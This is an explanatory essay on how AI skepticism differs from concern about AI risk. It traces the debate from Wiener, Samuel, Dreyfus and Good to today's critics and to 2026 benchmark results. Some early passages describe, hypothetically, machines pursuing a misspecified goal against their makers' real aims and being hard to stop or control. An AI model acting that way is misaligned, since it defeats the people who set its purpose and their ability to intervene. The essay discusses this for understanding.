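# AI skepticism and concern about AI risk: how the two positions differ

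## Two questions about AI and their separate histories

AI skepticism is the belief that current machine learning, in which computers pick up patterns from data instead of following rules that someone wrote out, is less capable or less significant than its promoters claim. Concern about AI risk is the belief that AI poses dangers serious enough to call for action, whatever their kind or date. These beliefs answer different questions. AI skepticism is about how much AI can do and how much it will change. Concern about AI risk is about how much harm it could cause. A person can hold both beliefs, one of them, or neither. (People also use "AI skepticism" for several other attitudes, including doubt about the dangers, which is one reason the debate gets confusing.)

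Most of the current argument is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train an LLM to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools such as a web browser. They have improved these models largely by scaling, which means adding computing power, data and parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts). One of the main disagreements between AI skeptics and their opponents is over how far scaling can improve LLMs.

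Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and a forecaster who uses a more demanding one will predict that AGI will arrive later. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people in nearly every intellectual domain. Both terms describe what a system can do, not whether building it would turn out well.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are damage that existing AI systems already do, such as fraud, discrimination and dangerous errors. A system can cause present harms by working badly. For example, a program that wrongly accuses people of benefit fraud would do less damage if it were more capable.

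Doubt about capability and worry about danger are both much older than LLMs, and they began as separate lines of thought.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it is doing.

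Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program at IBM. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as mobility and pieces gained or lost, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games and adjusts the weights to fit what won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines do not have completely effective control over them.

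Wiener worried about the speed of machines, and his concern did not depend on their being smarter than people. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. But if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may understand what it did only long after it has finished. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no signal telling him where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator can have a working off switch and not know that it is time to use it.

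The other half of the argument is about purposes. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the nuclear button. The fear was topical. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, points out that a president had two or three hours to call back bombers, while a decision to fire missiles took minutes and could not be reversed. A machine could not learn this job from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game whose rules define winning. If those rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may find a policy that wins under the rules but destroys the country.

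Wiener's tamer example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire."

One argument in the article does depend on how capable machines are. Wiener compared the intelligent machine to a clever slave, whose owner wants both intelligence and obedience. He argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible, so as machines improve, people come closer to the machine domination that the novelist Samuel Butler imagined in the nineteenth century. The bottle factory example doesn't depend on this argument. In the *U.S. News & World Report* interview *Machines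 Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener attributed the danger to "intellectual laziness" in people who don't realize what machines can and cannot do, which includes people who overrate machines as well as those who underrate them.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* four months after Wiener's article. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he made these denials:

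- A machine does not possess a will.
- Nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction.
- A machine has no intentions of its own. Whatever intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.
- A machine cannot do anything until someone has instructed it how to proceed.

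To believe otherwise, Samuel wrote, is either to believe in magic or to believe that the human will is an illusion.

In today's terms, Samuel was neither an AI skeptic nor concerned about AI risk. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and wanted to hand over to machines problems that then seemed to require human intelligence.

The refutation works reasonably well against the clever slave, because that image does suggest a machine with aims of its own. It is much weaker against the bottle factory. The factory has no will and its purpose is the programmer's, as Samuel insisted, but the owner still goes bankrupt. Likewise, a policy that wins the war game at the cost of the country is what Samuel called a subsidiary intention, because it follows by rule from a purpose that someone specified badly.

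Samuel seems to have seen this as a reason to blame people. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) accused those who shared Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings" and called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession." He also expected computers to take over many of the jobs that Wiener had thought beyond them. He suggested that Wiener had been so calm in 1952 because Wiener believed computers would always be severely limited. If that is right, Wiener once based his answer about harm on his answer about capability. But even in 1952, in a line that Samuel quoted with approval, Wiener said that the danger lay in machines embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings." Both men thought the fault would be human, but they disagreed about how much damage it could do once a fast machine was acting on it.

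### Dreyfus, Good and Lighthill on what machines could do

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complained instead that AI researchers were claiming far more than they had achieved. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began with predictions that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had made in 1957. Simon had said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics took seriously, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs.

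With two years to go, Dreyfus reviewed the results. The chess program that Simon had built with two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation with poor results. Everywhere, Dreyfus saw a dramatic early success followed by optimism, and then unexpected difficulties that nobody managed to overcome.

Dreyfus thought the difficulties had a common source. People keep a vast number of possibly relevant facts at the edge of awareness, tell what is essential in a situation from what is accidental, and leave an ambiguity unresolved until it matters. Dreyfus argued that digital computers can do none of this, because they need every piece of information to be explicit and definite. In his example, a handicapper betting on horses looks at age, jockey and past performance, but the result might depend on a horse's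 allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between jockey and owner that morning. A program that examined every such fact would never finish, but if it ruled them out in advance, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race.

From this he drew a map of what digital computers could and couldn't be programmed to do:

| Kind of activity | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
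| Simple formal systems | Checkers, some logical proofs | Programmable |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go | Programmable only to a small extent |
| Everyday, non-formal activity | Riddles, understanding natural language | Out of reach |

He thought real progress on the harder kinds would need an entirely different sort of computer, and the only existing model for one was the human brain.

Dreyfus's assessment looks solid as a report on the state of the field in 1965, but it has aged badly as a statement of limits. Computers beat the world's best chess players long ago, and LLMs translate natural languages well. A defender of Dreyfus could fairly point out that LLMs learn from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote down, which brings them closer to the different sort of machine he had in mind. But he said that such a machine could not be a digital computer, and LLMs run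 on digital computers.

In the paper, Dreyfus included Wiener among the people who had oversold the machines. He quoted Wiener telling a philosophy meeting in 1959 that chess programs could answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle game. Wiener also wrote in his *Science* article that chess programs played at a fair amateur level, while Dreyfus held that no program could play even amateur chess. Even if Dreyfus was right about all of it, the bottle factory would still overproduce, since running a factory at full output requires nothing he thought impossible. His criticism applies more to the war-game machine, because a program of the kind he described might be bad even at winning the game, but it would still be dangerous if somebody had already connected it to the missiles.

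In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, which could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People now usually call such a machine a superintelligence.

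Much of this argument rests on the definition. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task must also beat everyone at designing machines. But it does not follow that the improvements would keep coming quickly, because each one might be harder to find than the last. The argument also does not show that anyone can build the first such machine. Good thought someone would probably build it before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

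Good was the boldest forecaster but not the most frightened. His opening sentence was "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He raised the danger as a condition, writing that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Later writers who worry about superintelligence cite both men as predecessors. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) list Wiener and Good among those who pointed to the risks, and add that, to their knowledge, none of these people called superintelligent AI imminent. They also credit Wiener with clearly stating the basic problem, which they describe as deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives. This problem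 is the root of the argument for loss of control. Wiener's own concern was broader, because his machines only had to be faster than the people in charge of them.

Good was also one of the many people James Lighthill consulted when the British government's Science Research Council wanted an outside survey of AI. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, the council's head asked for the survey to help the council decide which AI projects to support. Lighthill spent two months on it, and it opens the collection that Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) published as the *Lighthill Report*.

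Lighthill divided AI research into three categories by motive. Category A was advanced automation, which aims to replace people at specific jobs. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. He found respectable progress in both, along with many disappointed expectations, and he called progress in speech recognition and machine translation very disappointing. Category B built robots that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, and its defenders justified it as a bridge between the other two. Lighthill reported a widespread feeling that B had done worst, both in results and in finding good reasons for the work. He argued that without B there was no single field of AI to fund, only two subjects with a little overlap. According to the introduction to the published collection, British academia, including the funding body, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

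Lighthill was judging what the research was worth, and readers can infer very little about danger from his low opinion of it. For example, though disappointed overall, he singled out the military for its "remarkable achievements" in codebreaking and guided missiles, and he compared a missile homing in on its target to a predator hunting its prey.

### Weizenbaum on what computers ought not to do

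Joseph Weizenbaum came to the question of harm as a computer scientist. At MIT in the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. People confided in it even though it understood nothing, and some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. This appalled Weizenbaum, and he tried to explain why in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

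Weizenbaum's central claim was that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. Two of his examples were judging a defendant and treating a patient. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question because it assumed that a computer with the right knowledge would be fit to judge. In his view, these jobs require respect and understanding between human beings, which a machine would not supply even if it produced the same words or verdict. He also objected to uses of computers with irreversible, hard-to-foresee side effects, unless they met a need that nothing else could meet.

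Weizenbaum also had doubts about what computers could do. He thought that human understanding comes from having a body and growing up among other people, so any intelligence a computer acquired would be alien to ours. He argued that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. That argument would fail if someone built a wise computer, but his argument about judges and therapists would still hold.

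Anyone who thinks that only results count would reject Weizenbaum's argument. They would say that if a machine gave fairer verdicts than human judges do, keeping the human judges would harm defendants. Weizenbaum's reply has to rest on what people owe one another, so a better computer would not refute it.

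## What people mean by AI skepticism

Dreyfus doubted that digital computers could play good chess, and Weizenbaum doubted that they should ever judge a defendant. People today would probably call both men AI skeptics, but a computer that played perfect chess would prove only Dreyfus wrong. To understand a skeptic's position, you need to know which claim they doubt and how strongly.

People can be skeptical in different ways of the claim that scaling LLMs will produce AGI by 2035. One skeptic might suspend judgment because she thinks the evidence is too thin to support any answer. Another might give the claim a 5% chance. Someone else might deny it outright, perhaps because he thinks LLMs lack something that scaling can't supply. These differences affect how much reason each has to plan for AGI. Suspending judgment doesn't rule it out, and a 5% chance of something so important may be worth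 planning for, but someone who is sure it won't happen has little reason to plan.

It matters even more which claim they doubt. People who call themselves AI skeptics, or whom others call that, doubt at least six different things:

- Present competence: that today's systems do useful work reliably.
- Understanding: that the systems grasp what their words mean, instead of only matching patterns in text.
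- The route to AGI: that current methods, mainly the scaling of LLMs, lead there.
- Economic and social significance: that AI will greatly change work, wealth and daily life.
- Danger: that AI could do serious harm, up to human extinction.
- The good faith of AI firms: that the companies are honest about their products and build them for the public's benefit.

AI skepticism covers doubts about AI's competence, the route to AGI, and AI's significance. AI risk skepticism is the belief that people overstate the dangers of AI, especially the catastrophic ones. Distrust of AI is disapproval of AI or the firms that build it, and it implies no view on how capable AI is. Doubt about the firms' good faith counts as distrust, since a person can think a company is dishonest and its product is extremely powerful.

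Doubt about whether AI understands anything is hard to classify. The political scientist Yascha Mounk argues in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* that if chatbots finish in moments what used to take skilled people weeks, they will transform the world however they manage it. That seems right, so doubt about understanding is AI skepticism only when the skeptic expects the lack of understanding to limit what the system can do. Many skeptics expect this, but a philosopher could hold that a machine understands nothing and still expect it to outperform everyone.

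People also confuse doubts about what AI can do now with doubts about the route to AGI. In *A Modern Luddite Guidebook to AI Discourse*, the blogger chluebi recommends asking whether a critic thinks the current model is bad or that AI will always be bad. A better model next year would answer the complaint about the current model, but it would be only partial evidence against the prediction that AI will always be bad.

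### One label for several doubts

The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, has separate entries for *AGI skepticism* and *AI Risk Skepticism*. The first covers objections to the idea that AGI will arrive soon, and the second covers the view that people overstate or misunderstand the risks. This division is sensible, but the AGI entry doesn't keep to it. For example, it includes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called AGI risk an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts people from more immediate threats. That is a claim about priorities, and someone could agree with it while expecting AGI fairly soon.

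The AGI entry also describes a panel that AAAI, a scholarly society for AI researchers, set up to consider the long-term future of AI. Its members were skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control. They still saw value in more research on how to understand and check the behavior of complex systems, which is consistent with doubting a danger without ruling it out.

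The terms are less clear on the EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good. The forum's topic *AI skepticism* has a title about AI in general, but it is defined as skepticism about arguments that advanced AI poses a catastrophic or existential risk. Another topic, *AI risk skepticism*, has the same definition and a title that fits it better. Even there, members have filed Nora Belrose's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* alongside Yarrow Bouchard's *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, although a reader could agree with Bouchard about the cars and still fear what a later system might do.

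Researchers have used the label in the same way. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues called a group of forecasters "AI skeptics" because they thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely. Yet the group's median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outthink people in over 95% of economically relevant fields. Most people would not expect that forecast from an AI skeptic, although it doesn't commit anyone to a view about current methods.

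### Riley's list of skeptics

The technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI skeptics into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think it is fake. Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, replied in December 2024 with *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, in which he tried to cover the whole movement. He described eight groups and gave the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus a category of his own.

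| Group | Members include | What they doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet | That LLMs can reason, form abstractions and solve new problems as people do; that scaling alone will produce AGI |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy | That fluent language shows understanding |
| Skeptics of AI art and literature | Ted Chiang, Eryk Salvaggio | That AI output can replace what people express through art and writing |
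| Skeptics of AI in education | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer | That AI will do for schools what its sellers promise |
| The "DAIR wing" | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender | That AI is inevitable; that big technology firms are working for society's benefit |
| The "neo-Luddite wing" | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | That the business model works; that AI will be good for workers |
| Skeptics of AI doom | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | That AI is powerful enough to kill everyone; that all AI products work as advertised |
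| Technical skeptics | Simon Willison, Sean Trott | No single claim: they study how the tools work and where they fail |
| Gary Marcus | | Several of these, from the abilities of LLMs to the likelihood of doom |

Some of these people are clearly AI skeptics by the definition above. The cognitive scientists doubt what LLMs can do now and how much scaling can improve them, although Riley adds that many of them are fairly optimistic about reaching better AI by other means. The neo-Luddites also qualify, since Riley describes them as thinking that AI may soon be discarded like NFTs, the digital collectibles that boomed in 2021.

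Skeptics of AI art mostly doubt its value. A novelist could accept that a model writes competent novels and still not want to read one, because nobody was trying to tell her anything. chluebi rightly lists this complaint separately from complaints about quality, because improving the model would not resolve it.

Skeptics of AI in education expect it to disappoint schools, as earlier educational technology did. They also worry that students will use it to avoid the effort of thinking. These complaints are in tension. Riley points out that the worry about students would make no sense if AI were fake. A student can only skip writing an essay if the tool can produce one that passes.

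DAIR is a nonprofit research institute that Gebru founded. In Riley's account, its members think AI and the people who build and promote it have significant and dangerous power. This view combines distrust with concern about present harms. It is not obviously AI skepticism, though some of the same people are AI skeptics on other grounds. Bender, a linguist, co-wrote the 2021 paper that described LLMs as "stochastic parrots," meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. Riley admits that his groups overlap a lot.

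Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, are listed mainly as AI risk skeptics. Riley says that people in this group like AI and can be quite optimistic about particular uses. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that some AI products don't work, so they are AI skeptics about those products.

Riley belongs to the movement he was sorting, and he warned that his list was incomplete and reflected his own view. Willison (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a short post about Riley's article, thought his own placement sounded right. But some people on the list would describe themselves differently. Riley put Timothy Lee among the skeptics of doom, but Lee wrote in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that skeptics think AI is "not just overhyped but practically useless." He placed himself between them and the people who expect AGI soon.

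Lee's usage is too narrow even for his own example. He presented Marcus as a skeptic of this kind, but he also quoted Marcus telling companies to concentrate on specialized tools such as AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts protein structures. Marcus therefore doesn't think AI is useless. In that passage, he objects to general-purpose systems and the money going into them.

In his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto Romero praised Mitchell, Chollet and Narayanan as the most valuable AI skeptics, but decided the label was misleading for them. He wrote that doubting the technology is different from doubting how the industry has chosen to use it. Mitchell replied in a comment that she preferred to think of herself as an AI scientist, because testing claims is a scientist's job.

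These distinctions matter because people often lose track of which doubt they are defending. chluebi observes that both supporters and opponents switch between arguments with quite different assumptions while holding on to "AI good" or "AI bad." For example, a critic might say that AI can't write, then that it will put writers out of work. Both could be true if employers are willing to buy bad writing because it is cheap. But the critic needs to say so, because the two claims otherwise seem to rest on opposite assumptions about how well AI writes.

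### A forecast that never changes

Another problem with defining AI skepticism as the belief that AI is less significant "than its promoters claim" is that promoters change their claims. A forecaster might predict in 1995 that AGI will arrive in 2040 and never change her mind. She would sound like an enthusiast when most experts say 2100, but she would be a skeptic when the heads of AI companies say 2027.

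Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted in 1999 that AGI would arrive by 2029. In an interview in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he recalls that people found the date alarming and that a conference at Stanford estimated 100 years instead. He now thinks 2029 is starting to look conservative. *How AI will transform physical world* (Bownds, 2024) quotes an essay in which Kurzweil jokes that he has gone from optimist to pessimist "without changing my prediction at all."

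Whether someone is called a skeptic can also depend on whom they are compared with. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that AGI was about a decade away and that the industry was pretending its products were better than they were. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes a chief executive who wrote that if this interview didn't pop the bubble, nothing would. But Karpathy said that ten years should count as a "very bullish" forecast. In a post quoted by the forecaster Schwarz, he called himself five to ten times more pessimistic than the people at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics."

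Karpathy's forecast looked gloomy because others were more optimistic. Roytburg compares it with the forecasts of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expected AI to surpass any human in any specialty by 2030, and Elon Musk, who expected AGI in 2025 or 2026. The same interview would have made Karpathy a leading optimist if Altman and Musk had predicted 2060.

A person can also remain an AI skeptic while his beliefs change. Suppose a critic says in 2020 that no language model will ever write a working computer program, and says a few years later that no language model will ever run a company. He has given up a large part of what he used to believe, but anyone who counts him as a skeptic in both years will miss that his first prediction was wrong.

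A relative definition of AI skepticism can be defended, but it is hard to apply because people don't share an idea of what normal expectations for AI are. "Expensive" is also relative, but people can use the word because they usually share an idea of the normal price. In Karpathy's case, two groups he might have met in the same week would have disagreed about whether he was an optimist. The problem mostly affects claims about dates and economic significance, which are matters of degree. A flat claim such as "LLMs don't understand what they write" means the same thing regardless of what AI's promoters are saying that year.

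So a skeptic should name the claim she doubts. Roytburg quotes a good example from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "better than almost all humans at almost all things." "I'm skeptical about AI" could mean almost anything on Riley's list. But if she says "I give Amodei's prediction a 10% chance of coming true by the end of 2027," a listener knows what she doubts and how strongly, and both can later check whether the prediction came true, provided they agree on what counts as "almost all things."

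Criticism of what AI can do now especially needs a date. Karpathy found the AI agents of October 2025 unreliable and bad at using tools, though he also called the remaining problems surmountable. Anyone who repeats his verdict a year later is making a new claim about different systems and needs new evidence.

### Doubters and deniers

People on several sides use the word "denier," which is harsher than "skeptic." In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), the AI safety researchers Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy distinguish AI risk denialism, which dismisses the idea that the dangers exist, from AI risk skepticism, which accepts that there is some risk but doubts its extent.

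This is a useful distinction, but the paper blurs it. It says that denialists may call the chance of harm negligible, which is an extremely low estimate of the risk, so denial and doubt differ only in degree. It also describes skeptics as more "respectful" than denialists, which is a difference in manners. And because the paper aims to classify these views by the type of mistaken thinking behind them, it treats skeptics as mistaken too, even though it views them more favorably.

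Mounk describes three kinds of "AI denialism": calling AI incompetent, calling it a mere stochastic parrot, and arguing that its economic impact will be small. All three are forms of AI skepticism, because they doubt what AI can do or how much it will change. His case is strongest against people who say that chatbots can't do anything useful, and much weaker against economists who expect modest effects. Mounk concedes that, when he was writing, the promised productivity gains hadn't arrived and AI hadn't disrupted office work wholesale. His explanation that organizations take time to change is decent, but an economist who finds it unconvincing isn't denying any facts.

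Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, uses the word "skeptics" for people who think that AI progress is slowing or that the boom is a bubble. In VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, he suggests that the public has gone into denial, as people do in the first stage of grief, because they can't face losing their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth. He also objects that denial leaves society less prepared for the risks of AI, and says he has warned about superintelligence for well over a decade.

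A person can think AI is a bubble without denying that it is powerful. Mounk notes that the dot-com bubble burst in 2000 and the internet transformed the economy anyway. Rosenberg's evidence against a bubble includes a survey in which 85% of organizations had increased their AI investment in 2025, but one would also expect to see that during a bubble. Even if some people doubt AI because it frightens them, that wouldn't show whether progress was slowing.

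Bender (2026) objected to the label "denier" in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, a newsletter post written partly in reply to another article by Rosenberg. She argued that the label is a way to dismiss critics as frightened, ignorant or given to wishful thinking. She said that she and her allies were refusing to accept the conversation's usual premises, such as that AI is inevitable and has promise, not refusing to take part in it. They wanted to talk about data centers, labor and the harms that AI products cause.

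Bender is right that diagnosing someone's motives doesn't answer their argument, though she calls her own opponents "tech bros" and "boosters." Accusing her of leaving people unprepared for the risks of AI is a little odd, since she spends so much of her time on its harms. Still, she goes beyond resistance when she puts "AI" in quotation marks, because she rejects the idea that the term names one thing. Anyone who thinks the systems have real promise can fairly ask her to defend her doubts about them.

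A firm denial can be correct, as when mathematicians deny that there is a largest prime number. So if "denier" is to mean anything worse than "person who disagrees," it has to describe how someone treats the evidence. Mounk's most persuasive example is Jia Tolentino, a writer for *The New Yorker*, who called AI "frankly gross" and said that it hallucinates, but admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. That leaves her poorly placed to judge how well a chatbot works, though she can find it gross without having used one.

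## The arguments that AI is less significant than claimed

Most reasons for AI skepticism fall under four arguments. Two are about what LLMs can do. Skeptics argue that predicting text can't produce understanding, and that making models bigger improves them less and less. The other two could be true even if AI is very capable. They are that test scores exaggerate how useful AI is at work, and that even a very capable technology takes decades to change an economy. Results from 2026 seriously weakened parts of the arguments about capability, but had much less effect on the rest.

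### Predicting text without understanding it

The argument about understanding runs like this:

1. An LLM learns which words tend to follow which others.
2. A system that learns only this has no grasp of what the words refer to, and no dependable model of the world they describe.
3. AGI requires that grasp, or that model.
4. So an LLM cannot become AGI, however large it gets.

Bender has done the most to defend the claim that a system that learns only word patterns doesn't learn meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and the linguist Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies so well that it can pass for one of the islanders. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't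 help because it knows only how the words "bear" and "stick" are used.

Marcus is more concerned with reliability. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he complains that LLMs lack world models and hallucinate even when users tell them not to. He told the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제 (2026) that LLMs are an extended form of imitation, good at what resembles their training data and weak in unfamiliar situations. He thinks AGI is possible but will require "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also wants a different design, one that learns how the world works from video and other sensory data. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

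The weak point of this argument is the assumption that a system trained to predict text learns only word patterns. There may be several ways to predict text. Suppose a page breaks off after "417 × 36 =". A model that has never seen this calculation can continue reliably only if it can work out that the answer is 15,012. Training on prediction therefore rewards a model for representing what the text is about, at least when that helps it predict. Experiments are needed to find out how far LLMs do this.

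The description of the training is also out of date. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to success. The octopus would also be more useful if it had spent a year building things and finding out which worked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and math, where a computer can check the answers.

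If LLMs can't cope with unfamiliar situations, they should do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet, one of the cognitive scientists on Riley's list, started the ARC series to test how well a system handles new problems. In ARC-AGI-3, the system plays small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

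That score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With a second harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9%. So the result depends heavily on the software around the model, and it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the LLM. The games are also small, closed worlds with a definite way to win. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

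The change in mathematics was just as large. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with final answers that a computer can check. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores cover different sets of questions, because Epoch had since found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound.

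Open problems are a better test of whether a model can only repeat what it has read, since nobody has published the answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that the results it hadn't put into a form a computer can check could contain errors.

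Earlier in 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accepted in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that LLMs sometimes solve open problems in mathematics. But they argued that success on particular tasks is not general intelligence, which requires robust performance across a wide range of unfamiliar settings. A system could indeed be a superb mathematician and still fall well short of AGI, but this is a much weaker claim than that LLMs fail at anything new. Marcus has made a concession like this before. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he admits that models beat Winograd schemas faster than he had imagined. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," where a reader needs common sense to tell what "it" refers to.

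A defender of this argument could say that Astra is more than a text predictor because of its reinforcement learning, tools and memory software. That may be fair, and Marcus has wanted hybrid systems for decades. But if every system that succeeds stops counting as a text predictor, the argument doesn't apply to the products companies are building.

### Diminishing returns from scaling

Some skeptics think LLMs could get much better in principle but that the usual way of improving them is running out:

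1. LLMs have improved mainly through scaling.
2. Each further increase in computing power and data brings a smaller improvement.
3. Money, electricity and good training data are limited.
4. So scaling will stall before it produces AGI.

Everyone accepts that, in one sense, more computing power brings diminishing returns. The researchers who first measured "scaling laws" found that a model's prediction error L falls with the computing power C used to train it, roughly as L = a/C^α, where a and α are constants fitted to the data. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting the remaining error by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Models improved enormously even though returns diminished in this way from the start.

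In late 2024, Marcus argued that progress had slowed since about 2022 and that the scaling laws no longer predicted how much models would improve with more data and computing. He said he didn't mean that progress had stopped. He cited Google's Gemini 2, which had scored 35.1 on a benchmark where its predecessor scored 34.3. He also pointed out that the heads of Microsoft and Google had both said the field would probably need new breakthroughs. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes a later talk in which he called the scaling laws "empirical observations, like Moore's Law." He's right that they are observed trends, which can end.

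The main problem with the argument is that returns per unit of computing power can fall while progress per year holds steady or speeds up, because companies can multiply their spending and researchers can find better methods. Determining whether AI has slowed down therefore requires comparing what the models can do from year to year.

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The top score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, puts level with each other on the index. Epoch AI calculated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. By this measure, progress was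 accelerating when Marcus announced a slowdown. However, the index has no natural unit, so a 15-point gain in 2024 may not represent the same increase in ability as a 15-point gain in 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure. It gives models tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later corrected a modeling choice that had raised recent values by up to 20%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about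 a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A model with a 50% time horizon of a week can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. The horizon depends on which tasks METR chose, and the model fails about half of those that take a person a week, a failure rate few businesses would accept from a contractor.

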